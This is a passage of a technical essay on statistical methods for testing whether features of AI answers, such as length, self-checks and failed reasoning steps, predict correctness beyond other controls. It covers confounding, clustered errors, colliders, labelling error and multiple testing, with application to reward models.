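The conditional mutual information is the average number of bits that the feature $F$ adds about correctness once the controls $C$ are known. It is zero exactly when the feature and correctness are independent given the controls. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) proves that in this case adding the feature does not improve the squared error or log-likelihood of the best possible predictors.

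The predictors a developer actually fits may be much worse than the best possible ones. Suppose 70% of long answers are correct with headings and 50% without, while 50% of short answers are correct with headings and 70% without. If all four groups are the same size, 60% of answers are correct both with headings and without. A logistic model with one term for length and one for headings then shows no gain from headings, but a predictor that can treat headings differently in long and short answers gains 0.03 bits per answer from them. Williamson and colleagues warn that overly simple models can mislead in this way, and they use flexible machine-learning methods to estimate both predictors. A developer can at least add terms for combinations of features, or check whether a method such as boosted decision trees shows a gain that logistic regression misses.

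### Why the comparison stays within questions

Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, trained a small model to check claims against documents and to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They sorted its test answers into ten groups by length of reasoning. Accuracy was highest in the middle groups and lower for the shortest and longest reasoning. But Rao and colleagues point out that length varies with the difficulty of the claim, and the model judged each claim only once. A developer therefore can't tell from this pattern alone whether rewarding medium length would improve accuracy.

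The distortion can be large. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed 4,091 attempts by people to solve 400 visual puzzles. Among people who attempted the same puzzle, those who solved it took about 27% longer on average than those who failed. But people also spent less time on easy puzzles and solved them more often. The two tendencies nearly cancelled in the pooled data, where successful attempts lasted only about 8% longer. The pooled figure therefore understates how strongly time is related to success on a given puzzle.

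Wang found the opposite pattern for AI models. Within a puzzle, failed attempts had longer reasoning traces, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. But each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models, and differences in their habits can affect it. On another of Wang's tasks, a test of reasoning about relations, the sign of the result for AI models depended on whether the analysis estimated the puzzles' difficulty from the models alone or from the models and people together. Several answers from one model to each question would avoid both problems.

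Instead of fitting a free intercept for each question, researchers commonly use a random intercept, which treats the questions' difficulties as draws from a normal distribution. This requires less data but assumes that difficulty is unrelated to the features. If hard questions produce long answers, the coefficient for length will partly reflect differences between questions. Wang addressed this by adding the feature's average for each puzzle as a separate term, which lets the relationship within puzzles differ from the one between them.

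Even two answers to the same question may differ in how hard the attempt was. A model may make an early mistake and write several more steps trying to correct it. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) compares the number of reasoning steps models wrote with a length the experimenters assigned at random. In one set of conditions, longer reasoning appeared to help when the analysis used the models' own step counts, but appeared to hurt when it used only the variation from the random assignment. An incremental test can show that longer answers are more often right among those a model already writes, but not that making the model write more would improve its answers.

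### Splitting the data and computing intervals

Answers to the same question share its topic, its difficulty and any error in its answer key. If some of them are in the training data and others in the test data, a flexible model can identify the question from the answers' features and predict correctness from the difficulty it learned for that question in training. All answers to a question, including answers to translations or light rewordings of it, should therefore be on the same side of the split.

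The same dependence affects the margin of error. In Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an Anthropic researcher explains that a standard error computed as if every answer were an independent draw is wrong when several answers share a question. The size of the problem depends on how similar the answers are. *GYROval* (2026) gives a formula from survey statistics, the design effect:

$$1+\rho(\bar n-1)$$

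When observations come in groups, the variance of an average grows by a factor of $1 + (\bar n - 1)\rho$, where $\bar n$ is the average group size and $\rho$ is the correlation within groups. With 16 answers per question and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 5.5. An average over 4,800 answers is then about as precise as one over 870 independent answers, and its standard error is more than twice the naive one, which treats all the answers as independent. Miller found a larger discrepancy in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

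Question intercepts remove the part of this dependence that comes from shared difficulty, but not all of it, because a feature may matter more on some questions than on others. For example, self-checks might catch many errors in long calculations but hardly any in questions about definitions. The results for 16 answers to one question would then still be correlated.

The researcher can handle both problems by computing the gain in log-likelihood separately for each held-out question, averaging these gains, and calculating the standard error from how much they vary between questions. Because both predictors are tested on the same questions, questions that are hard for both add little noise to the difference. Miller recommends paired comparisons for this reason when two language models are tested on the same questions. For measures such as R-squared, the researcher can use a bootstrap, which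 repeatedly resamples the data with replacement and records how the result varies. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that resamples whole groups, such as all the answers to a question.

These methods need enough questions, and sampling more answers to the same few is no substitute. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50 groups. It estimates that with 11 to 20 groups, a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) is stricter and advises against the standard intervals for fewer than a few hundred data points. For small sets of grouped questions, it recommends a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly.

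Confidence intervals matter most when a feature appears to add nothing. In the 400-answer example, the estimated effect of length is exactly zero once the self-check is in the model. But even if all 400 answers were independent, the 95% interval would extend about 10 percentage points on either side of zero, so a developer with only these answers could not rule out that length adds 8 points. Williamson and colleagues also point out that a gain can never be negative with the best possible predictors. Zero is then the lowest possible value, and ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable there, so they developed a separate test for this case.

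Testing many features can make useless ones look predictive. Of 40 useless features tested at the 5% level, two on average will pass by chance. *Content associations with answer selection and engagement* corrects for testing 12 topics in each model. A developer who starts with an automatically generated list of features needs a similar correction, or a fresh set of questions to confirm the features that pass.

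### Length, review and failed steps in reasoning

The most thorough comparison of answers to the same question comes from Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* They wanted to settle a dispute about whether reasoning models, which write a long trace before they answer, do better when the trace is longer. Some researchers had improved accuracy by inserting the word "wait" to make models continue and reconsider, while others had found that shorter traces did better.

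Feng and colleagues studied ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 mini, DeepSeek R1, and several from the Qwen 3 and GPT-oss families. The questions were 300 problems from US mathematics competitions, 50 at each of six levels of difficulty, and the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Each model produced 16 traces per question, which gave about 8,000 traces per model. The researchers measured three features:

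- **Length** is the number of characters in the trace.
- **Review ratio** is the share of those characters in passages that check, restate or undo earlier work. Another language model, Llama 4 Maverick, decided which passages these were and agreed with human labels about 90% of the time.
- **Failed-step fraction** is the share of reasoning steps that belong to abandoned attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned each trace into a diagram of connected steps and coloured the failed ones. It judged whether the model had given up on a line of reasoning, without seeing the correct answer.

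They dropped questions on which a model's answers were all correct or all wrong. For the rest, they subtracted the question's average from each trace's feature value and from its correctness label, then correlated the differences. This serves the same purpose as fitting a separate intercept for each question. They analyzed each model separately because the models differ in style, and some review their work a lot without being less accurate.

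Longer traces were less likely to be correct for most models, on both mathematics and science. Traces with a higher review ratio were also more likely to be wrong for most models, but less likely for Claude 3.7 on mathematics. The failed-step fraction was the most consistent predictor, and traces with a larger share of failed steps were significantly more likely to be wrong for all ten models on both sets of questions. The correlations in mathematics were clearest at the three hardest levels. On easier problems, longer traces and more review were sometimes associated with better results for the DeepSeek models.

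These results undermine the idea that more checking is always a good sign, but they do not yet test incremental validity. Each correlation controls for the question but not for the other two features. A logistic model in an appendix, with a random intercept for each question, also includes only one feature at a time. The features overlap by construction, because an abandoned attempt makes a trace longer and returning from it may count as review. Feng and colleagues suggest that failed steps drive the results for length and review. If so, length should stop predicting correctness once the model includes the failed-step fraction, as it did in the 400-answer example once the self-check was included. They had the data to test this, but they report no model that includes both length and the failed-step fraction.

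The analysis also doesn't control for temperature, the setting that determines how random a model's choice of words is. Except with Claude, the researchers spread the 16 traces over four temperatures. If a higher temperature makes traces both more rambling and more often wrong, some of the correlation within questions comes from temperature, and controlling for it would remove that part.

### Selecting traces and cutting out failed branches

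Feng and colleagues also ran two experiments that they regard as evidence of causation. In the first, each model answered every question 64 times, and they kept the answer whose trace had the lowest failed-step fraction. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, this method was roughly 5% to 13% more accurate than choosing at random. It also improved every model's results on GPQA-Diamond. Choosing the shortest trace or the one with the least review (or, for Claude, the most review) also helped most models, but less.

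This shows that the failed-step fraction is useful for picking answers, which is how best-of-N sampling uses a reward model's score. It is little evidence of causation, because choosing among finished traces doesn't change them, and a feature that is only correlated with correctness would work as well. The error bars also omit the uncertainty from the choice of problems, since the researchers resampled the 64 candidates for each problem but kept the same 30 problems. If the reported gains are in percentage points, they amount to 1.5 to 4 more problems solved, and a different set of 30 could give a noticeably different figure.

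Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment on 180 competition problems from the same collection as before. For the Qwen models, choosing the shortest trace, or the one with the least review, reduced accuracy to zero. They suspect that these problems were in Qwen's training data. That might explain unusual traces, but a model that has memorized a solution should be able to give it briefly and correctly. Perhaps the shortest of 64 traces was often defective. Whatever the cause, a correlation across all of a model's answers does not reliably predict whether the most extreme answer is correct.

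The second experiment did change the traces. The researchers took 80 incorrect traces from DeepSeek R1 and 160 from GPT-oss-120B and cut each one off just after a failed branch. They made a second version without the branch and a third with a short summary in its place. The model then continued from each version eight times, for a total of 11,520 continuations. These are the shares that reached the correct answer:

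| | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the branch helped in every case, by 8 to 14 percentage points. Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt continues to bias a model's reasoning after the model abandons it. This is plausible, especially because a summary, which keeps the information but drops most of the text, helped nearly as much as removal in three of the four rows.

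The choice of traces probably exaggerates the effect, however. They all ended in a wrong answer, so they are likely to contain more unlucky steps than usual. Cutting almost any passage and rerunning the model from an earlier point would undo some of that bad luck. A fairer comparison would also remove successful passages of similar length from the same traces, to see whether removing failed ones helps more.

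Feng and colleagues took all their measurements from the reasoning trace. A reward model that scores only the final answer has no access to the abandoned attempts in that trace, so it can't use the failed-step fraction, even if the fraction predicts correctness very well.

### Studies that consider several features

Researchers usually test features one at a time, even features that developers deliberately put into a reward. In *ARCHER*, Dixit, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained small models to solve mathematics problems with a calculator and rewarded them for several things besides the right answer. They report how well each part of the reward separates correct solutions from incorrect ones, with an AUC of 0.78 for proper use of the calculator, 0.69 for an orderly process and 0.63 for similarity to a reference solution. The process and similarity parts both give credit for a verification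 step, so they could be predicting correctness partly for the same reason. The combined reward reached 0.84, but its largest term is correctness itself, so this figure is no evidence that the parts complement each other.

*Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) comes closer by putting 43 features into one logistic model. Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use, sorts thinking into levels such as remembering, applying and evaluating. The features are the length of the trace, the share of it at each of six levels, and how often the reasoning moves from any level to any other. Across 9,132 solutions to mathematics problems, the strongest predictor of a correct solution was a move from applying a method to evaluating the result, which resembles a self-check. Longer traces alone are unlikely to account for this, since the logistic model also includes length.

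A large coefficient doesn't show how much a feature adds to the prediction, because the fitting method shrinks coefficients towards zero and, when two features overlap, may keep one and discard the other almost arbitrarily. Refitting the model without the move from applying to evaluating, and comparing the two versions' predictions on held-out questions, would show how much that feature adds. The study balanced correct and incorrect solutions for each combination of model and dataset, but this doesn't remove differences between questions. For example, evaluating results may simply be easier for models on easy problems.

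In Wang's analysis of the visual puzzles, wrong traces contained on average 0.43 more hedging expressions per 1,000 characters than correct traces of the same length from the same model on the same puzzle. Wang predicted hedging from correctness, the reverse of the procedure described here, but in a linear model the association is zero in one direction exactly when it is zero in the other. So hedging carries information about errors that length does not, at least on this task. The models failed most of these puzzles (one got 380 of 400 wrong), and the result may not hold on tasks where they usually succeed.

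It is less clear that the feature measures hedging. Wang's list of expressions includes "wait", "actually" and "let me reconsider", which a model may write when it is unsure but also when it has found a mistake and is about to correct it. Feng and colleagues used "wait" and "reconsider" to find passages that might be review. If the statistical model included review as a control, hedging might add little to the prediction, or expressions of doubt and checking might have opposite associations with correctness.

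## Choosing the features to control for

A feature's incremental validity depends on which other features are controlled for. In the 400-answer example, length predicted correctness on its own but did not improve the prediction once the self-check was included. Two researchers with the same answers and labels can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a feature, without miscalculating, because they control for different features.

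### Leaving out a control that matters

When a model omits a feature that matters, that feature's effect shows up in the estimates for features correlated with it. In simple cases this error is easy to calculate. In the 400-answer example, self-checks were worth 35 percentage points and were 40 points more common in long answers, so they account for all of length's 14-point advantage (40% of 35).

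The same calculation can be applied to controls that nobody measured. Suppose answers with headings are still 10 points more accurate after the researcher controls for length and self-checks. A critic objects that headings may only indicate that the model had found the right method before it started writing. If using the right method raises accuracy by 40 points, it would have to be 25 percentage points more common among answers with headings to explain the whole gap. The researcher can read a sample of answers to see whether a difference that large is plausible.

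*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of an omitted control. The study combines six measurements into a score meant to reveal reasoning that a model does not write out. As a check, it computes the score on single-step arithmetic and factual lookup, which need no multi-step reasoning. The score was significantly positive in five of eight tests on these tasks. After an adjustment for length, it was marginally positive in only one, and that result was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

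Control tasks like these would also be useful for reward-model features. If self-checks seem to predict correctness on questions that ask only for a capital city, where there is hardly anything to check, the researcher has probably failed to control for some other feature.

### Features that overlap

Adding every available control creates a different problem, because many features measure nearly the same thing. Suppose word count and character count have a correlation of 0.98 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.30 with correctness. In a linear model, either one alone gives an R-squared of 0.090 and the two together give 0.091, so each adds only 0.001 to the other. A researcher who tests each one while controlling for the other would conclude that neither matters, but dropping both loses the whole 0.091.

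Long feature lists easily end up with such pairs. Feng and colleagues computed many measures from their diagrams of reasoning traces. One, "flow coherence", is the share of steps that lie on a path from the problem to the final answer, and another, "reasoning efficiency", has almost the same definition. Because they correlated each measure with correctness separately, the overlap did not affect the results, but in a joint model it could make both measures look useless.

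The simplest remedy is to test related features as a group. For example, the researcher can compare a model that includes all the measures of length with one that includes none of them. The researcher should group features by their meanings or their correlations with each other, before seeing which features predict correctness.

Shapley values offer another way to divide the credit. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for sharing a joint payoff among players. The researcher adds the features to the model one by one, in every possible order, and averages the gain that each feature brings when it enters:

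$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{k!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\left[v(B\cup\{j\})-v(B)\right]$$

Here $k$ is the number of features, $B$ is the set of features before feature $j$ in a given order, and $v$ is the R-squared of a set of features. Adding word count raises R-squared by 0.090 when it enters before character count and by 0.001 when it enters after, so each of them has a share of about 0.045, and the shares add up to the total R-squared.

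This divides credit fairly, but it is a poor test of incremental validity. In the 400-answer example, length gets a Shapley value of 0.010 even though it adds nothing after the self-check, because the value averages that zero with the 0.020 length adds when it enters first. Shapley values also depend on how many near-copies of a feature are on the list. Suppose headings are unrelated to length and have an R-squared of 0.040, which ranks them below word count, whose Shapley value is 0.045. If someone adds a token count that behaves like the other two measures of length, each of the three gets 0.030 and headings rank first, although the answers have not changed.

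### Controlling for too much

Some controls remove what makes a feature useful. Suppose 80 of 100 answers with a self-check have no arithmetic slips, compared with 50 of 100 answers without a self-check. Answers without slips are correct 90% of the time and answers with slips 10%, whether or not they contain a self-check. Answers with a self-check are then correct 74% of the time, and the others 50%. This 24-point advantage disappears once the researcher controls for slips.

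If the model found and fixed its slips by checking, controlling for slips hides this benefit of the self-check. But the same numbers could arise if careful attempts have fewer slips and also happen to mention checking. The self-check would then be only a sign of care, and controlling for slips would correctly show this. A regression on finished answers cannot distinguish these cases. If a reward model can find slips itself, there is little reason to give extra credit for a self-check. Otherwise, the self-check is useful evidence.

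In the extreme case, the control is nearly the same as the correctness label. Suppose a researcher tries to hold "overall quality" fixed by controlling for the verdict of a strong grading model, which agrees with the label 98% of the time. The self-check's 35-point advantage in the 400-answer example shrinks to 2 points among the answers the grader passes and 4 points among those it fails. Every other feature's advantage would shrink in the same way, and the researcher might conclude that none of the features matters.

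These controls can be hard to spot. For example, a researcher might control for whether an answer matches the most common final answer among the 32 attempts at the same question. If 20 of the 32 attempts are correct and give the same final answer, this control is identical to the correctness label for that question.

### Features that look useless on their own

A feature can also have no predictive validity alone and gain some when another feature enters the model. Psychologists call this suppression. Here are another 400 answers, sorted by length and by whether they show their working:

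| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Shows working | 105 of 150 correct (70%) | 45 of 50 correct (90%) |
| Doesn't show working | 15 of 50 correct (30%) | 75 of 150 correct (50%) |
| All | 120 of 200 correct (60%) | 120 of 200 correct (60%) |

Long and short answers are equally accurate overall (bottom row), but long answers are 20 points less accurate both among answers that show their working and among those that don't. Long answers show their working more often, which raises their accuracy, but whatever else makes them long, perhaps padding or repeated attempts, lowers it by the same amount.

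For this reason, the near-chance results for length on four of the five benchmarks in *Preference Proxy Evaluations* do not show that a reward model should ignore length. Length might still predict errors among answers with the same amount of working. It is also risky to screen features one at a time and keep only those that correlate with the label. *UNMASK* begins by testing each candidate pattern separately against the label, so it would discard length in this example before any control could show that length is useful.

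### Ratings and other reactions to the answer

Controlling for how much people liked an answer can create an association between a feature and correctness where none exists. For example, suppose there are 100 answers in each combination of correct or wrong and with or without headings, so headings are unrelated to correctness. Raters like both correct answers and headings. They approve 90 of the correct answers with headings, 60 of the correct answers without, 60 of the wrong answers with headings, and 10 of the wrong answers without.

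Among the approved answers, 60% of those with headings are correct (90 of 150), compared with 86% of those without (60 of 70). When raters approved an answer without headings, they had some other reason, usually that it was correct. Among the answers that the raters did not approve, those with headings are also less often correct (20%, compared with 31% of those without). A researcher who controls for approval would therefore conclude that headings are a sign of error.

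Statisticians call a variable like approval a collider because two causes both affect it. Upvotes, a grading model's preferences and the reward model's own score are also colliders. The problem arises even without a regression if the dataset contains only selected answers. For example, if a developer collects only answers that users kept or that won a round of best-of-N sampling, headings might predict errors only because of how the answers were selected.

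### Controls measured with error

The researcher also has to measure the controls, and measurements of text are often wrong. Return to the first 400 answers, where length truly adds nothing to the self-check. Suppose a language model decides which answers contain a self-check and gets 20% of them wrong in each direction, regardless of length or correctness. On average, the data now look like this:

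| | Long answers correct | Short answers correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as having a self-check | 70.0% of 112 | 57.5% of 64 | 12.5 points |
| Labelled as having none | 49.5% of 88 | 42.1% of 136 | 7.5 points |

Length now seems to help in both rows because the labels are more reliable for some answers than for others. Self-checks are common in long answers, so 96 of the 112 long answers with the label really have one. They are rare in short answers, so only 32 of the 64 short answers with the label do. Length helps predict correctness because it helps predict whether the self-check is really there. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) analyses the same problem for misclassified racial groups. Its formula splits a regression estimate into sampling noise and a systematic part that comes from mixing the true groups together in the recorded ones.

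More data makes this mistake look more convincing. With 400 independent answers, the average effect of length across the two rows is about 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold for significance, but with 4,000 answers it would be about six standard errors from zero.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show how widely this affects claims of incremental validity. They simulate 120 summer days on which ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both rise with the temperature. Sales and deaths have a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces it to about zero, as it should. But controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt leaves a correlation of 0.33, which is highly significant. In 10,000 repetitions, ice cream sales appeared to predict deaths over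 and above the heat ratings 92% of the time.

The heat ratings had a reliability of 0.4. Reliability is the share of a measurement's variance that reflects the thing it is supposed to measure. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate how often a useless predictor passes a test at the 5% level when the predictor and the control have the same reliability:

| Sample size | Correlation of the control with predictor and outcome | False positives at reliability 0.4 | False positives at reliability 0.8 |
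|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

Psychologists usually consider a reliability of 0.8 acceptable. The error rate typically peaks when reliability is between 0.3 and 0.7. Below that range, measurements are so noisy that any effect, true or false, is hard to find. The self-check labels in the example have a reliability of about 0.35, which is inside the range, even though the labeller is right 80% of the time.

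Noise can also make near-copies look like separate useful features. Westfall and Yarkoni consider two measurements of a single trait that has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. Each measurement has a reliability of 0.8. When both are included in the same regression, both are significant in more than 65% of samples of 300 people. A developer could easily conclude that "checks its work" and "reconsiders its steps" are two good habits when both labels are imperfect measurements of the same habit.

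Someone who has only the noisy labels will predict correctness better by also using length, so the extra credit that length gets is appropriate for pure prediction. But it doesn't show that length matters among answers that are truly alike in their self-checks. A reward model processes the whole answer and may detect self-checks more accurately than the researcher's labeller does, in which case it doesn't need length as a substitute.

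Labelling errors do harm when their rates vary between traces. Feng and colleagues compared their automatic labels for review with labels they made themselves on 30 traces. The automatic labeller missed about 16% of the review text and wrongly counted about 3% of the rest as review. If these rates were the same in every trace, the measured share of review would be a rescaled version of the true share and would work just as well as a control.

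Errors that average to zero can also bias a comparison. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a case where a language model's estimates are slightly too high for one group and equally too low for another, which distorts the difference between the groups. The same can happen with a control. Suppose a labeller scores answers for completeness from 0 to 10 and, for equally complete answers, gives long ones a point more than short ones. Among answers with the same score, the long ones are then a point less complete. If each true point of completeness adds 5 percentage points of accuracy, length will look 5 percentage points more harmful than it is.

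### Correcting for labelling errors

The most direct remedy is to label each answer several times. If three independent labellers are each wrong 20% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. In the example, this cuts the false effect of length from 12.5 and 7.5 points to 8.6 and 4.2. Five labellers would cut it to 5.5 and 2.4. The improvement depends on the labellers making different mistakes, and a language model asked three times may repeat the same mistake.

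Repeated labels also show how common errors are. Two independent labellers who are each wrong 20% of the time will agree on 68% of the answers, because they are both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. If the two labellers are equally good, a researcher can infer their error rate from how often they agree. Having people carefully re-mark a sample is better, because it gives separate error rates for correct and incorrect answers and shows whether the errors depend on length.

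Once the error rates are known, the researcher can correct the estimates without knowing which individual labels are wrong. Of the 200 long answers, 112 have the self-check label. If $t$ of them really contain a self-check, then

$$0.8\,t + 0.2\,(200-t) = 112,$$

which gives $t = 120$. The same calculation on the correct answers shows that 90 of these 120 are correct, or 75%. For short answers it gives 30 of 40, also 75%, so the false effect of length disappears. Dias, Motta and Aono (2025), in *Correction of estimator bias in linear regression with categorical covariates*, derive a general correction from the same ingredients: the probabilities of the true categories and the probabilities of each recorded category given the true one. In their simulations, correcting the intercept was crucial for a significant improvement.

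When a control has several imperfect measurements, researchers can fit a structural equation model, which treats the measurements as noisy signs of an unobserved quantity and estimates their reliability along with the model's other parameters. Westfall and Yarkoni tried this on data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires and reported how often they did various things. Both questionnaires are meant to measure the same traits of extraversion, conscientiousness and openness. In ordinary regressions, the two versions of a trait often seemed to contribute separately to predicting behaviour, but in the structural equation models they almost never did.

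A researcher with only one measurement has to assume its reliability, and Westfall and Yarkoni recommend trying a range of values. For example, the second questionnaire's measure of honesty and humility predicted illegal drug use beyond the five traits in the first only if the reliabilities were at least 0.78. The estimated average reliability was 0.74, so they considered the evidence weak at best.

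These corrections require a larger sample. Westfall and Yarkoni found that, to detect a partial correlation of 0.2 (the correlation that remains after controlling) 80% of the time, a study would need about 200 observations with a perfectly measured control, 400 with a reliability of 0.8 and 2,300 with a reliability of 0.4. For a partial correlation of 0.1, the figures were 800, 1,600 and probably tens of thousands. They assumed that the control was strongly related to the feature under test, which is when controlling matters most. A study with several answers per question would need even more answers, so improving the labels may be cheaper.

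Corrections for labelling error also assume that the feature has a true value. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* describes a dispute about this assumption in personnel psychology. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter corrected the correlations between tests and job performance for measurement error, to estimate the relationship between the underlying qualities. Borsboom and Mellenbergh objected that the correction assumes the test measures the intended quality, which the correlation was supposed to help establish. The objection also applies to vague features of text. If labellers disagree because nobody has decided whether "wait, that's odd" counts as a self-check, a correction will produce a precise estimate for a feature that hasn't been defined.

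### Why every test needs assumptions

Even with perfect measurements, no test can establish that a feature adds nothing without assuming something about how the controls relate to the feature and to correctness. Shah and Peters (2018) prove this for controls that vary continuously in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. If a test has a false-positive rate of at most 5% for every useless feature, whatever those relationships are, then its chance of detecting any useful feature is also at most 5%, at any sample size. Such a test detects useful features no more often than declaring 5% of features useful at random.

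The proof uses a case in which the control encodes the feature. Suppose the control is the average probability that the model gave to the words it wrote, a number like 0.4173 with many more decimals, and that the twelfth decimal is odd whenever the answer contains a self-check and even otherwise. Anyone who knew the control exactly would know whether there was a self-check, so the self-check would add nothing. But data from this case would look practically identical to data from a case in which the self-check does add something. A test that reliably finds no effect in the first case must therefore miss the effect in the second.

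A test needs an assumption, such as the uncontroversial one that the twelfth decimal of a control does not matter. Researchers usually assume that the chance of being correct changes smoothly with the controls, or that it follows a logistic curve. The theorem does not apply to a control with only a few values, because the researcher can test the feature separately at each value, as in the tables of long and short answers. Exact character counts are whole numbers, but when almost every answer has a different count, the researcher faces much the same difficulty in practice.

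Shah and Peters propose a test whose assumptions are easier to judge. The researcher predicts the feature from the controls and separately predicts correctness from the controls, using any suitable regression method. For each answer, the two prediction errors are multiplied together to give $R_i$. If the feature adds nothing, these products should average about zero, which the researcher checks with

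$$T=\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar R}{\operatorname{sd}(R)}.$$

A value of $T$ above about 2 or below about −2 is evidence that the feature adds predictive information. The main requirement is that both regressions predict reasonably well, meaning that the product of their mean squared errors (measured against the best possible predictions) shrinks faster than $1/n$. Neither regression has to be very accurate on its own. The formula assumes independent observations, so it needs adjusting when there are several answers per question.

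The test can miss effects that cancel out, such as headings that predict correct answers when the answer is long and wrong ones when it is short. Shah and Peters suggest also testing transformed versions of the feature, such as headings multiplied by length, as long as the researcher doesn't choose them by looking at the data.

Whether a feature "adds nothing" therefore depends on the type of model as well as the list of controls. It is more accurate to name both, for example by reporting that headings improved the R-squared of boosted decision trees by less than 0.002 after controlling for length and shown working.

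### Searching through hundreds of features

Researchers increasingly use programs to generate candidate features. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes preference data with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a text's numerical representation into many components, few of which are active for any one text. The method needs no hypotheses in advance. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in six datasets. One of these concepts was the use of several paragraphs with headers.

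A search of this kind can suggest controls that nobody would have thought of, but it needs a correction for multiple tests when there are many candidates. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common one, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 500 candidates each feature needs a p-value below 0.0001. This makes even one false positive unlikely but misses many real effects.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure allows some false discoveries but limits their share of the features that pass. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/500. If that is the 20th, which must be 0.002 or less, the 20 features with the smallest p-values pass. When the tests are independent, the share of false discoveries is at most 5% on average.

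*UNMASK* first merges patterns that have similar descriptions and occur in largely the same texts. It then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction on one part of the data and retests the surviving patterns on another. None of the 95 candidate patterns survived in the part of RewardBench 2 about following precise instructions. *UNMASK* notes that there may have been no surface signal, or that its yes-or-no patterns may not have been able to express one.

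Knockoffs test each feature with all the others as controls. For every real feature, the researcher builds a fake one that has the same statistical relationships with the other features but no connection of its own with the label. A real feature passes only if it clearly predicts the label better than its fake does. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies this method to sparse autoencoders. Building good fakes requires a good model of how the features vary together, which is one way to supply the assumption that Shah and Peters show is necessary. Modeling tens of thousands of features this way is impractical, so the study first keeps only those with the highest average activation. This step could remove a rare feature that nearly always signals an error, such as one for stopping in mid-sentence.

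Holding back some data is important even with these corrections, because the search adapts to the examples it uses. A developer should therefore treat the suspected faults in *RewardExplainer*, which come from only 50 pairs of answers, as hypotheses to test on other questions. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) splits its text into three parts, for training the autoencoder, scoring the features and testing what they do. It also shows that an unsupervised ranking can favour features tied to very common or very rare words. When the study ranked features by how often they were active, every "most interpretable" feature had "the" as its top word. The top words of the first twelve "most selective" features occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text.

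### Fixing the controls in advance

Ten possible controls give 1,024 different lists of controls. Someone who tries enough of them can probably make a feature look useful or useless, perhaps without intending to. Researchers should therefore choose the lists before they see how the features relate to correctness. They can use a separate set of questions to define the features, measure labelling errors and find near-copies.

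Several lists are better than one, because each answers a different question. For a self-check in mathematics, a researcher might use these, all with comparisons among answers to the same question:

| Controls | What a gain from the self-check would mean |
|---|---|
| None | Answers with a self-check are more often right |
| Length, headings, lists, temperature | The advantage is not explained by the answer's form or by the randomness of sampling |
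| The same, plus shown working and solution method | The advantage is not explained by the approach to the problem either |
| The same, plus arithmetic slips | The self-check carries information beyond the slips it may have removed |

Ratings, grading models' verdicts and agreement with the most common answer should not be on any of these lists. The researcher should also state in advance the type of model, the groups of features to test together, the correction for multiple tests and the smallest gain that would matter. If a language model labels any of the controls, the researcher should report results corrected for labelling errors, or at least a range of results based on plausible error rates.

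The researcher should report the results for every list, even if they disagree. If the self-check has an advantage over the first three lists but loses it when slips are included, this suggests that answers with self-checks are better because they contain fewer slips. Reporting only the result for the last list would make self-checks look worthless.

Counting how many of the 1,024 possible lists of controls a feature passes on could mislead. Each control is missing from half of the lists, so if one control accounts for a feature's whole advantage, the feature could still pass on the 512 lists that omit it. A similar count is useful for checking how to build a score. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* recomputed its score for all 63 combinations of its six measurements on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The score was positive in at least 95% of the combinations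 and significant in at least 84%.

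## Comparing a feature's predictive value with the weight the reward model gives it

The methods described so far use answers and correctness labels but no reward model. In the first 400-answer example, answers with a self-check are correct 35 percentage points more often than the others, whichever reward model a developer uses. The weight a reward model gives self-checks can change while the answers stay the same. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) scored the same conversations with two versions of an open reward model from OpenAssistant. The earlier version scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text with otherwise identical features. The later version, after further training on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, scored harmless text 2.09 points higher. To judge whether a weight is deserved, a developer has to measure both the weight and the feature's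 predictive value.

### Brunswik's lens model

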